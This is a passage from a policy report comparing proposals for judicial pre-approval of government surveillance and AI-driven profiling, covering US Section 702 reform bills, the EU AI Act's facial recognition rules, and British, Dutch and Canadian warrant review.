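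*Chatrie* also leaves the government's purchases of data unsettled. Agencies have argued that *Carpenter* applies only when the government compels a company to hand over records, and in *Chatrie* Google was responding to a warrant. Opponents of purchases still have a good argument, because the Court relied on what a person expects to keep private, and that expectation is the same whether the government demands the data or pays for it. The government can answer that nobody should expect privacy in records that a broker will sell to any customer.

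Whether AI analysis can itself be a search is a harder question. Suppose an agency lawfully obtained 50 harmless records about an organiser, including a parking receipt, some public posts and a donation, and a model used them to infer the organiser's religion, health and closest friends. *Carpenter* suggests that a collection of records can deserve protection even if a single record doesn't, because together they reveal much more. But that case was about how police obtained the records, whereas this agency already has them and learns something new only by analysing them.

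Judges have come closest to answering this question in disagreeing over whether a Section 702 query needs its own constitutional justification. Those cases concerned private messages, which the Constitution protects strongly. A challenge to the analysis of bought data and old case files would have a weaker constitutional basis, and the people profiled would first have to learn that the profiles exist. Congress can require a judge's approval without waiting for the courts, even where the Constitution does not require it.

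### The proposals compared

Several bills would require a judge's approval where agencies now act alone. They differ mainly in which data they cover and how much evidence they require. The last row describes a proposal by Alex Joel, a former intelligence official, that is not part of a bill.

| Proposal | When a judge must approve | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Before an agency accesses an American's messages or similar private data after searching foreign intelligence databases | Probable cause |
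| Surveillance Accountability Act | Before federal law enforcement accesses Americans' private digital data | Probable cause |
| Bill by Representative Jim Himes | Before the FBI sees the results of a Section 702 search for a U.S. person | The results are reasonably likely to include foreign intelligence |
| Joel's plan | Before an agency sees the results of a "sensitive" Section 702 search | The search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence |

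The Government Surveillance Reform Act is the most detailed of the 2026 proposals. According to the section-by-section summary from Senator Lee's office (*Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, 2026), an FBI agent could still search for the Ohio shipping clerk who wrote to an arms dealer abroad. The agent could also see metadata such as the dates of their emails if the search had a foreign intelligence purpose. But to read the clerk's messages, the agent would need a criminal warrant, an order from the surveillance court or an emergency authorisation under FISA.

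The bill makes three exceptions. An official could read the messages without approval to prevent an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to defend against a cyberattack, or if the person concerned consented. The government would have to notify the surveillance court and Congress when it used either of the first two exceptions.

The bill's definition of a query suits language models better than the present rules do. It covers any use of terms to retrieve information, "whether manually or by automated means", and the warrant rule applies to searches meant to retrieve information about Americans, even if nobody types a name. A prompt asking which of the arms dealer's contacts are Americans would therefore be covered. The SAFE Act, a separate bill by Senators Mike Lee and Richard Durbin, also includes automated means in its definition of a query.

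The surveillance reform bill also treats access by software as access. Agencies would have to record each automated access and the employee who was its "proximate cause", so an analyst could not blame the system for searches it generated. An agency would apparently need a warrant before letting a model read the clerk's messages, even if no person saw them. That is stricter than the "human observability" test, which gives information full protection only when a person sees it or the system acts on it. But the bill's definition of access depends on retrieving information, so the NSA could argue that software that labels every message on arrival retrieves nothing and needs no warrant.

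The same rules would cover foreign intelligence that agencies collect outside FISA, for example under Executive Order 12333. This would remove one way of avoiding the surveillance court. The bill also covers any information that police would need a warrant to demand, not just messages, so *Chatrie* probably extended it to a few hours of phone location data without any change in its wording.

The bill addresses purchased data mostly through a ban. Federal law enforcement agencies could not buy Americans' personal data from brokers, and they would need a warrant for location records however they got them. A separate provision would generally stop intelligence agencies from acquiring datasets about Americans. Both rules exempt datasets from which the agency cannot reasonably remove Americans' records. This exemption could become a large loophole, because agencies could more easily claim that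 removal is impractical for bigger and messier datasets. Law enforcement could also buy data drawn solely from lawfully obtained public sources, if every company in the chain of sale swore that it had obtained the data legally.

The bill would also address the faults in the Carter Page applications. It would require inspectors general to check a random sample of FISA applications for accuracy and completeness, which could show how often judges approve misleading requests. Agents would have to certify that they had reviewed evidence against their own case.

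Representative Thomas Massie's Surveillance Accountability Act would cover more kinds of data but fewer agencies. It would require federal law enforcement to have probable cause before accessing Americans' private digital data, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*. This requirement would apply even to investigations that don't use Section 702. But the bill might not cover an intelligence agency that isn't enforcing the law.

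Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, would send the FBI's searches to a judge but use a much lower standard, which Joel describes as essentially the one FBI staff already apply to themselves. An independent judge would have to see a reason before the FBI read the results. But nearly every written request can meet that standard, so the approval rate may again be close to 100 percent, with no easy way to tell whether the judge had prevented anything.

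Joel's plan keeps the same standard but applies it to fewer searches. The FBI's deputy director must already approve searches for politicians, political groups and journalists, and an FBI lawyer must approve those for religious groups. Joel would have the surveillance court approve them too, using the justifications that agencies already write. Searches for someone involved in a protest would also go to the court, and the government would need a foreign intelligence reason that was not a pretext. Other searches would continue without prior approval, and the court would check them afterwards. If an agency kept breaking the rules, the court could temporarily require prior approval for more kinds of search.

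The plan focuses the judges' time on the searches most open to political abuse. But it relies on officials to recognise that a search is sensitive. A search for a senator's email address is easy to spot, but a request for "people spreading foreign propaganda about the election" might return a journalist nobody had named. The rule would work better for AI if it also applied to the results.

### The arguments about delay and early leads

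Opponents of a warrant rule argue, as former Justice Department official Matt Olsen did in 2023, that an order takes too long to get and that officials following an early lead often cannot show probable cause. The Trump administration also considers the current safeguards sufficient.

The delay is real, but supporters can point to the exceptions for emergencies, consent and cyber defence. An agent who learned of an imminent attack could read the messages at once and tell the court afterwards. A company under attack by foreign hackers could consent to a search for its own name, or the FBI could use the cyber defence exception. Delay would matter most in urgent cases that are not emergencies, such as when a suspected spy plans to leave the country next month.

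An AI system could also reduce the wait. Because the Government Surveillance Reform Act restricts access to search results but not the search, a system could search everything, withhold Americans' messages and show the analyst how many it found. The analyst could keep working on the foreign targets while lawyers prepared an application for access to the withheld messages. But the government would have to design the system to keep the model from reading them and using them in its other answers.

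Early leads are a bigger problem. Suppose an informant gives the FBI a vague tip that a student in Chicago may be helping a foreign terrorist group, and nothing suggests an imminent attack. The FBI cannot show probable cause, and asking the student for consent would reveal the investigation. Under the stricter bills, agents could not read the student's messages with a foreign target, even though the government already had them. They could use the metadata, interview other people or look for public information, and apply to a judge if they found enough evidence.

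Supporters of a warrant accept this drawback because the same rule already applies if the FBI wants to wiretap the student directly. Opponents reply that a wiretap collects new messages from everyone the student talks to, whereas the search returns only messages the government has already lawfully collected. They also point out that the search may quickly clear an innocent person. But the student loses some privacy either way, and an agent who finds nothing suspicious may keep looking.

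The Himes bill and Joel's plan are meant to meet the objection about early leads. An agent with a plausible tip could satisfy their lower standard, and a judge would still review the request. Joel acknowledges that the government might also object to the delay under the Himes bill, since many searches would go to the court. His own plan would send fewer, but no judge would review searches about ordinary people that are not sensitive.

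A strict warrant rule could also increase surveillance of some people. Joel points out that an agent who has to prove that someone works for a foreign power may as well apply for a full FISA order, which gives the government access to all of the person's communications, not just those with one foreign target. This might not happen often, because the evidence must be strong in either case, but it would be worth counting such cases after any change in the law.

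Whether later review is enough depends on how much harm a bad search can do. In its 2025 review of Section 702, the surveillance court said that 0.66 percent of the FBI's reported searches for information about Americans had failed the querying standard. Correcting these failures afterwards might be adequate if all of them were harmless mistakes. But if even one gave the White House a political opponent's private messages, an audit six months later could not undo the disclosure.

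### Where the bills stand

Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December 2026. Massie's bill had been in the House Judiciary Committee since 23 April. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have banned many data purchases, passed the House in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would revive the proposed ban and renew Section 702 until April 2030 with a warrant requirement.

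Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that do not pass before the present Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both houses. Eighty civil rights groups have asked Democratic leaders for new limits on data brokers, location tracking and FISA, according to Mother Jones. Himes, who is due to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, expects Congress to pass a "very different" Section 702 if it waits until 2027, but he has urged Republicans to renew the law before then. Durbin, the top Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, doubts they can, according to Banner and Backbone. President Trump, who has asked his officials to get the law extended now, could veto a stricter version next year.

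These proposals all control access to data, and none would require a judge to approve the use of an AI system as such. In the protest example, the Government Surveillance Reform Act would probably stop a federal law enforcement agency from buying the organisers' location history. Its warrant rule for searches would not apply to the travel records and old case files unless the government had collected them for foreign intelligence. The analyst could also still read public social media posts. The analyst could then use a model to combine these records, files and posts into a profile of each organiser's associates, finances and movements without asking a judge, though the profile would be less detailed than before.

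## Europe's rule of prior authorisation for live facial recognition

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places, except for three purposes. Even for those, police must first get approval from a judge or an independent authority. But the Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, which is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's main field. The records of British and Dutch reviewers, who approve the use of intelligence powers in advance, are a better guide to that work.

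### What the ban covers

The Act uses the term "remote biometric identification" for recognising people without their active involvement by comparing a trait, such as a face, voice or way of walking, with a database. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is outside the ban because it only checks a claimed identity.

For the rule to apply, the identification must also happen in real time, in a place open to the public, and for law enforcement. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a concert, where a system that checks everyone's face on arrival works in real time. If police instead film the arrivals and search the recording after a crime, a looser rule applies. The Act sets no minimum delay, but the Commission considers the delay significant at least once the person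 has probably left the place.

Police cannot avoid the rule by hiring a contractor. It covers a transport company that scans passengers on police instructions, but not a bank that looks for fraudsters on its own behalf. It also does not cover social media or chat rooms, because they are not physical places.

### From national law to deletion

Suppose police in a European city believe a murder suspect will pass through the central station on Saturday, and they want the station's cameras to compare every passing face with the suspect's photograph. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current rules for such a request.

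The country must already have passed a law allowing the practice. Article 5 only limits what a country may allow, so without a national law the ban is complete. The law must specify the permitted purposes and crimes, and the procedure for requests and supervision. It can be stricter than Article 5 but not looser. The Act permits three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
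- preventing a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine and present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying someone suspected of a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

The murder suspect falls under the third purpose. A shoplifter would not qualify, and neither would someone the police know only for organising a lawful protest.

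Even for a permitted purpose, police may use live facial recognition only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, describes an exception for terrorist threats, when police may not know whom to look for. Article 5 of the Act does not explicitly include that exception, so a court may have to decide whether it exists.

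Before using the system, police must assess its effects on fundamental rights. They describe how often they will use it, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, and who will supervise it. The assessment covers the system in general, much as program approval does, but police write it themselves and send the results to a regulator without needing anyone's approval. They must also register the system in an EU database before using it, although in an emergency they can do this shortly afterwards.

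Police must then get approval for each scan by sending a reasoned request to a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. *Recital 35*, part of the AI Act's preamble, calls for an "express and specific authorisation" each time, so a judge could not approve a year of unspecified scanning.

The judge must be satisfied, based on objective evidence or clear indications, that the scan is necessary for and proportionate to its purpose. At the station, the judge would weigh the harm the suspect might do if police did not use the system against the intrusion on thousands of travellers. The judge must also limit the scan to the time, place and people strictly necessary, which might mean six hours, two entrances and one photograph.

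Probable cause under FISA mainly concerns the evidence against the target, while minimization rules protect most other people. The European test makes the effect on bystanders part of the decision to authorise a search. That suits AI searches, which often examine many people to find a few. But "proportionate" is vaguer than probable cause, and two judges could reasonably disagree about whether to allow facial recognition at the same station.

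If police learn that the suspect is already on a train, they can start scanning at once. They must request approval without undue delay and within 24 hours, compared with seven days under FISA. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs. Article 5 sets no deadline for the ruling, so a slow judge could leave an unjustified scan running for more than 24 hours.

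A match is not enough for an arrest. Two trained people must separately confirm it, the Future of Privacy Forum explains. If the cameras scan 50,000 travellers and wrongly match one in 10,000, they will produce about five false alarms and at best one correct match.

Police must notify two national regulators of each use. The regulators report every year to the European Commission. Their reports include the number of requests the judges or authorities decided and the results. The Commission must publish combined figures.

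### Searches of recorded footage

The rule for recorded footage is looser in almost every respect.

| | Live identification | Recorded footage |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A judge or an independent authority | A judge or an administrative authority, subject to judicial review |
| Latest time to ask | Before use, or within 24 hours if urgent | Within 48 hours, urgent or not |
| Crimes covered when looking for a suspect | Listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any specific crime |
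| Use without approval | None, apart from the delay in urgent cases | First identification of a possible suspect |
| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The exception for a first identification is broad, because police often search footage to find out who someone is. If a camera films a protester breaking a window, police can identify the protester without authorisation, provided that objective facts link that person to the crime. They may not identify everyone else at the march, because the Act forbids untargeted searches with no connection to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person.

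The stricter rule for live scanning makes practical sense because live scanning lets police follow people and stop them on the spot. But a protester who fears ending up on a government list is no better off if police identify them from a recording the next morning. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, notes that countries may restrict searches of recordings further or ban them.

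The rule for recordings was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it. According to Mondaq, the Act's first substantive amendment took effect in July 2026 and moved the start date for many high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, to December 2027.

The amendment did not change the approval procedure for live identification. It lets agencies reuse parts of their data protection assessments when they assess the effect on fundamental rights, which saves work but may encourage copying. It also added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

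### National laws and the Hungarian case

It is hard to find a complete list of the countries that have allowed live identification, or figures on requests and refusals. The Commission's yearly reports should eventually provide those figures.

Hungary passed a law allowing facial recognition to monitor Pride events. Legal experts say the AI Act prohibits this, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. Thirty-one digital rights groups raised the case in an open letter to the European Commission, after many of the 27 member states had missed the deadline for naming a regulator. Requiring a judge's approval does not protect people if a government passes a law to bypass the requirement and no regulator or court intervenes.

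A regulator can check whether a government has used live facial recognition. France's data protection authority examined the Interior Ministry's use of video analysis software that offers facial recognition as an option. Biometric Update's *EU ban on high-risk AI comes into force with crucial details unresolved* reports that the authority concluded in December 2024 that the ministry had not used live facial recognition in public spaces. The authority also sent six formal notices to municipal police forces for breaking the rules.

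### Objections to the exceptions and the approvers

Some members of the European Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition altogether, while national governments pressed for exceptions. One member, Svenja Hahn, called the final text an "attack on civil rights" that could allow disproportionate use of the kind seen in authoritarian states, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*.

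Defenders can point to the closed list of purposes and to the sentence threshold, which helps ensure that a crime is serious enough, according to the European Commission's *Recital 33*. But the threshold refers to the maximum sentence, and courts may usually impose much less. It also depends on national law. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog, Spain and Germany have made the crimes tried by the International Criminal Court part of their own law, but Italy has not. Police might therefore get permission to look for a suspect in Madrid but not in Rome. The terrorism exception is looser still, because a "foreseeable" attack need not be imminent.

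Approval also does little to stop the cameras from deterring people from activities such as protest, because they cannot tell whether a judge has limited the scan to one murder suspect. Limits on time and place help only if scans are rare enough that people do not expect them.

Another worry is that the approver need not be a judge. Article 5 requires an administrative authority to be independent and its decisions to be binding, but does not say who should appoint its members or how hard they should be to dismiss, so a government could choose compliant people. But a specialist body can include technical experts, whom most courts lack, and the Dutch board that reviews intelligence requests has often refused ministers.

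### Britain's two-stage approval

Before a British intelligence agency can intercept someone's calls or hack their phone, a minister must decide to issue a warrant and a Judicial Commissioner must approve that decision. Officials call this the "double lock". The Commissioners are serving or retired senior judges. They review whether the minister was entitled to find the warrant necessary and proportionate, applying the principles that courts use to review other government decisions. Unlike a judge, the minister answers to Parliament.

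The Commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Eight were for hacking, three were to keep material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality, one was for interception and one was for a large personal dataset. The report lists about 7,200 decisions in the categories for which it gives refusal figures, so the Commissioners refused roughly one in 550. In 93 cases they asked for more information before deciding, and they approved most of those after the applicant answered or revised the request.

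Most British requests never reach a Commissioner. Public authorities made about 364,000 authorisations in 2024, about 346,000 of them for communications data, such as who called whom. Officials decide most of those, but a Commissioner must approve any request meant to identify a journalist's source. In one case, an anonymous caller told a regional newspaper where to find two explosive devices. Police asked for one hour of the newspaper's incoming call records, and the Commissioner agreed. The Commissioners approved all 13 such requests in 2024. Alex Joel's plan for Section 702 would similarly have officials handle ordinary searches and judges handle sensitive ones.

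The Commissioners' office also inspects the agencies, which could reveal facts that an application left out. It carried out 393 inspections in 2024, and members of its panel of technology experts joined some of them. It has begun examining how agencies use AI, including tools that help prepare applications or analyse the data they collect. It is building software that will let a Commissioner flag a warrant for inspectors to check later.

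These inspections depend on access to documents and on funding. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the office certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and released them only in September 2024. The government then cut the office's funding for 2025/26 by about 4 percent, and the office warned that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections.

British reviewers also rely on the agencies to tell the truth. MI5, the domestic security service, gave false evidence to the High Court and to the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance, in proceedings about an informant known as Agent X. In July 2026, the Commissioners' office (IPCO) published its findings on how this happened in *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court*. The false evidence went to courts rather than to a Commissioner ruling on a warrant, but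 a Commissioner would have the same difficulty detecting it.

### The Dutch review board

In the Netherlands, too, a minister decides first. If the interior or defence minister approves a request from the civilian or military intelligence service, a three-member board called the TIB decides whether that approval was lawful, and the service may not act if the board finds that it wasn't. Two members have broad experience in the judiciary and the third is a technical expert. The board checks whether the measure is necessary, proportionate, as targeted as possible and the least intrusive one that would work, and whether the request meets the formal requirements.

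In 2025 the board reviewed 4,615 requests and found 206 of them, or 4.5 percent, unlawful. The share in 2024 was 3.6 percent, and Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten* puts the number of unlawful requests that year at 159. The agencies revised about 70 percent of the requests rejected in 2025, for example by narrowing them, and then obtained approval. The board never approved the other 60, or 1.3 percent of all requests.

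The board classed more than a quarter of the civilian service's rejected requests as avoidable because they lacked required information or reasoning. It partly blamed the service's decision to do less internal legal checking. Other refusals arose from disagreement over the agencies' frequent requests to target people or companies whom they did not suspect of anything but who might lead them to a suspect. The board accepts this in some cases, but far less often than the agencies would like.

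Most approvals last three months, so the board regularly sees what an operation has produced. It reported that the agencies were intercepting more and more internet traffic from cables but had obtained little relevant information for the volume. The board considers that low yield when the agencies ask to continue. In the American phone records program, judges repeatedly renewed the collection, relying largely on officials' statements about its value.

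In urgent cases a minister can give oral permission, and the agency can start before the board has ruled. The agencies used this procedure for 2.9 percent of requests in 2025, down from 5.7 percent in 2023. The board found that they had used it unlawfully four times but imposed no consequences.

A temporary law has changed the board's role since July 2024. It covers investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, among other matters. For several powers, it removed the board's binding advance review. On some points, it replaced that review with binding supervision by another body, the CTIVD, during and after the operation. It also dropped the requirement that cable interception be targeted at the exploratory stage, and the agencies then sampled more streams of data.

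The law also let ministers appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. In May 2025 the Council overturned one of the board's refusals and ordered it to decide again, because the board had misunderstood the scope of the minister's permission and how the agency would reduce the data. Appeals can correct such mistakes, but only ministers can bring them, and nobody represents the people under surveillance. The board now writes much longer refusals in case of an appeal, which is a burden for an organisation of 17 people.

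The agencies applied the temporary law to only 70 requests in 2025, and the board refused three. One was a request to extend an operation that had run for years. The board saw that it would probably have to refuse, so it suggested that the agency also apply under the ordinary law to avoid interrupting the operation. It approved that second request immediately. The suggestion may have been sensible, but the board was no longer an entirely detached reviewer once it had helped the agency find a lawful route.

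The government plans to replace the board and the CTIVD with a single overseer under a new law expected in 2028. Both bodies support a merger because the people who approve an operation could then follow what happens afterwards.

### Why the refusal rates are not comparable

| Reviewer | Year | Requests | Refused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Judicial Commissioners | 2024 | About 7,200 | 13 | 0.2% |
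| Dutch TIB, first decision | 2025 | 4,615 | 206 | 4.5% |
| Dutch TIB, never approved | 2025 | 4,615 | 60 | 1.3% |
| Canadian Intelligence Commissioner | 2025 | 14 | 1, in part | 7% |

The Dutch board's refusal rate in the table is more than twenty times that of the British Commissioners, partly because the two countries record refusals at different stages. A British Commissioner with doubts can ask for a revised application and then approve it, so no refusal appears in the total. The Dutch board can also ask questions first, but it formally rejected many requests that the agencies later corrected. If Britain had counted all 93 of its queries as refusals, its rate would have been at most about 1.5 percent. In the United States, the surveillance court's refusal rate for 2025 was either 7 percent or zero, depending on whether the count included drafts.

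Countries also differ in how many requests they review and how much each request covers. The Canadian Press (2026) reports that Canada's commissioner reviewed only 14 ministerial authorisations, so one partial refusal produced a rate of 7 percent. In the Netherlands, a year-long operation may come before the board four times and count as four requests. Many routine extensions can lower the refusal rate even if the board is strict with new operations.

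The reviewers apply different tests too. The Canadian commissioner reviews whether a minister's conclusions were reasonable, and so can approve decisions the commissioner would not have made. The Dutch board must also decide whether a measure is as targeted as possible, so it can reject a request on a ground that another country's reviewer might never examine. None of the totals shows how many weak requests a minister or an agency's own lawyers stopped earlier.

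The 60 Dutch requests that never got final approval are more informative than the percentages, because each was something a minister had approved but the agency could not do. But some of the 60 may be requests the agencies dropped because they no longer needed them.

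## What a pre-approval law for federal AI would have to contain

The bills before Congress in 2026 would limit how agencies buy, search and read data, but an analyst could still use a model to profile a protest's organisers from old case files and public posts without asking a judge. To prevent that, Congress would have to require approval for the analysis itself. Most of the rules such a law would need correspond to something that went wrong at the surveillance court. It is less clear whether the Constitution lets judges approve this kind of analysis, whether a president would accept the requirement, and whether the judges would have time.

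### The protest request under a draft law

Congress would first have to define a sensitive use. Agencies could easily get around a definition based on the analyst's purpose. In 2024 Congress banned FBI searches of Section 702 data for purely criminal purposes, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* argues that the ban had little practical effect because officials can describe most searches as also serving foreign intelligence. If the definition relied on the word "query," an agency could argue that typing a prompt isn't a query, a loophole that Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* points to.

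It would be safer to define the uses that need approval by what the system produces. The law could cover any use of a federal AI system that picks out an identifiable U.S. person and describes that person's associates, movements, finances, beliefs or likely behaviour, either from private messages or by combining two or more sources. Scores and labels should count even if nobody has read them, because software may label someone an "organiser" long before an analyst asks. Summarising one public speech would need no approval. Congress would probably want an exception for material that agents obtained with a warrant and are using in the same investigation. Otherwise an agent comparing a fraud suspect's emails and bank records would have to go to a judge twice.

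The law should require every federal agency, and any contractor or state police force working at a federal agency's request, to apply for a judge's approval. The person running the investigation should swear to the facts in the application. In the last renewal of the Carter Page surveillance order, the supervisor who swore to the facts had relied on an email that a colleague had altered.

For the contents of a request, Congress could borrow from the U.S. Senate's *S. 4402* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in April. It would make the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence report on every AI system with access to raw FISA data, including its purpose, testing, developer, training data and known limitations. Before giving a new system access, they would have to notify the presiding judges of both FISA courts and four committees of Congress, and assess whether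 the use is lawful. But the judges could not refuse, and the notice would not name the people the agency meant to investigate. An application in the protest case would need to cover both the system and the people:

1. Model: the version, its standing instructions, and test results showing how often it links the wrong person to an event.
2. Data: the travel records, location data, posts and case files it will search, with the legal authority for holding each.
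3. Targets: the three organisers by name or, if the agency doesn't know who they are, the rule the model will use to identify them.
4. Tasks: the exact prompts or, for a longer job, the goal and the permitted steps.
5. Limits: for example, 30 days, no profiles of the organisers' friends, and no sharing with other agencies.
6. Contrary evidence: anything in the agency's files that weakens the case, with a log of how the agency looked for it.

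Agents in the Page case did not pass on much of the contrary evidence, so the judges never saw it. A log of the agency's searches for such evidence would let the court's staff check how hard it had looked, and the staff should also be able to search the files themselves. Looking for contrary evidence itself intrudes on the organisers, so the results should go only to the court and the lawyers preparing the request.

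The legal standard is the hardest choice. FISA's version of probable cause would exclude many reasonable requests about domestic bomb plots, but a standard that required only a likelihood of finding useful information would allow almost any request. A middle course would require specific facts suggesting that the named person is involved in a listed serious crime or is working for a foreign power. The judge would also have to find that the profile is necessary and narrowly tailored. According to a summary from Senator Lee's office, the Government Surveillance Reform Act would apply a similar test when the government demands technical help from a communications company.

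The standard also needs a rule about protest. Joel would extend FISA's First Amendment clause to searches for Americans, but that clause only bars findings based "solely" on protected activity, so one suspicious-looking fact would be enough to get around it. Under a stricter rule, the judge would cross out every sentence about speech, worship or assembly and ask whether the rest of the request meets the standard. For example, if a request says that an organiser has led six marches and once had lunch with a foreign diplomat, the judge would consider only the lunch and should refuse the request.

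The law should provide a lawyer to argue against the government's request. The surveillance court can appoint an amicus but had never done so for an individual surveillance application by the end of 2023. Congress has written a stronger rule for the Alien Terrorist Removal Court, which handles deportations that depend on classified evidence. There, a permanent resident who cannot have even a summary of the evidence must get a "special attorney". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026), this lawyer can read the evidence and challenge its truth, but faces a fine or prison for disclosing it to the client. An AI law could create a permanent office of such lawyers, who would act in every sensitive case and see the agency's logs. They could also appeal an approval, which nobody can currently do on the target's behalf.

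In an emergency, the agency could start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours, the limit that the European Union sets for live facial recognition. FISA's limit was also 24 hours at first and is now seven days. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Implementation of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1981) records that the Reagan administration wanted 48 hours. If the court did not approve the emergency results in time, the system could lock them automatically. If the judge refused, a log of who had opened each profile would show which analysts to keep off the case.

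The logs must be hard to alter. One method is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. The agency sends the newest code to the court every hour. If someone later edits an old entry, every code after it changes and no longer matches the court's copy. This exposes tampering but not unlogged searches, which were the problem with the FBI's participants filter. Congress would therefore have to forbid agencies from running models on Americans' data outside systems that log everything automatically.

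Inspectors from outside the agency would later compare a random sample of approved requests with the full files and publish the error rate. Carter Page learned only through a leak that he had been under surveillance, so the law would also require the agency to notify people within, say, three years of profiling them, unless a judge agreed to a delay.

O'Keefe suggests civil and criminal penalties for federal employees who wilfully use AI without the required approval, and for companies that wilfully help them. Joel supports criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations of the query rules. But the Attorney General might not prosecute officials who had done what the White House wanted, and the president could pardon them. Liability for companies is more promising, because a supplier that could be sued has its own reasons to refuse. The people profiled should also be able to sue, and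 the time limit for doing so should start on the day they are notified.

### Whether judges may do this work

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies", which usually means disputes between two sides. They may not give advisory opinions, meaning legal advice given without a real dispute to resolve. A judge who rules on a FISA application hears from only the government, and there is no lawsuit. Since the early 1980s, criminal defendants have argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court therefore violates Article III. They have lost every time, in rulings that the court lists on its website.

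The main reason is that judges have always issued search warrants, also in one-sided proceedings. In *United States v. Torres*, a case about television surveillance, a federal appeals court said that courts of general jurisdiction have historically had the power to issue warrants even without a statute. It compared a warrant to the exchange of evidence before a trial.

Section 702 was a harder case because the judges review general procedures rather than a request about a particular person. Jamshid Muhtorov, who was convicted partly on evidence derived from Section 702, argued that the judges were giving advice "in the abstract". The Tenth Circuit (2021) disagreed, as the Ninth Circuit had before it. According to Casemine's summary of the decision, *Affirmation of Reasonableness for Section 702 Surveillance*, the Tenth Circuit did so because the surveillance court's rulings, unlike advice,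 bind the government.

Both appeals courts were considering how the government collects messages, whereas the protest profiles draw on files it already has. Another part of the Tenth Circuit's opinion suggests that this difference could matter. Muhtorov also argued that agents needed a judge's approval to use an American's messages after collecting them. The court replied that merely using lawfully collected messages is not a new search, just as police do not conduct a new search when they cite seized evidence in their next warrant application. It left open whether a query is different. If profiling the organisers involves no search, a judge's approval is not really a warrant. The comparison with pretrial evidence is also weaker, because most profiles would never lead to a trial.

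No court has ruled on such a scheme, but the approvals would probably survive a constitutional challenge. Congress has long had the surveillance court rule on requests, such as those for business records, that may not need a judge's approval under the Fourth Amendment. In 2014 the court approved searches for individual phone numbers even though it held that the Constitution did not protect the records. Two appeals courts have also accepted its review of a year's procedures, and deciding whether the facts about one organiser meet a legal test is more like ordinary judicial work. Courts would be more likely to reject the law if it asked judges whether a model was safe or wise to use, since that is a question of policy. Congress could strengthen the law by giving Americans a legal right not to be profiled without an order and having the opposing lawyer defend that right, so that the judge would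 have a dispute to settle.

### The 1981 ruling on physical searches

The surveillance court cannot review the government's use of AI unless a statute gives it that power. In 1980 the Carter administration began asking the court's judges to approve secret searches of foreign agents' belongings, although FISA then covered only electronic surveillance. The judges approved three searches without written opinions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence questioned the approvals because no statute expressly gave the judges this power, and the court's own legal adviser concluded that they did not have it.

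In June 1981 the Reagan administration applied for another search and, in a memorandum filed at the same time, argued that the court had to refuse. Presiding Judge George Hart refused the application, and the other judges agreed. Hart wrote that the court "has only such jurisdiction as the FISA confers upon it", plus whatever that necessarily implies. The refusal gave the government what it wanted, since it had explained in its memorandum that the Attorney General would go on approving such searches alone if the judges lacked authority.

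Hart's opinion quoted a warning by Senator Birch Bayh that, without a statute, a future administration could claim "inherent power" to search Americans' homes. Congress did not act until 1994. By then the Attorney General had approved a warrantless search of the home of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer suspected of spying for Moscow. Ames pleaded guilty before any court could rule on the search, but the Clinton administration was worried enough about its legality to ask for a change in the law (Donohue, 2021, *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*).

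If an agency voluntarily asked the court to approve its protest profiles today, the court would probably say it lacked jurisdiction, as it did in 1981. The court can attach conditions to something it already supervises, as it did with the phone records, so it could restrict the use of AI on Section 702 data. It has no such power over travel records or data from a broker.

Congress could extend an AI law to any new method that reveals as much about a person as the methods it lists. FISA similarly leaves judges something to interpret, because part of its definition of surveillance depends on whether a criminal investigator would need a warrant. In 1980, when the government asked to use a monitoring technique in limited circumstances, this allowed the court to rule that the technique needed approval in all the circumstances of the case.

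### A president who claims inherent power

The 1981 memorandum also asserted that the president, as commander in chief and head of foreign policy, may approve searches of foreign powers and their agents without a judge. It cited several appeals court decisions in support. Hart did not rule on the claim. A future president could make the same claim about AI, as the Bush administration did about surveillance after 2001.

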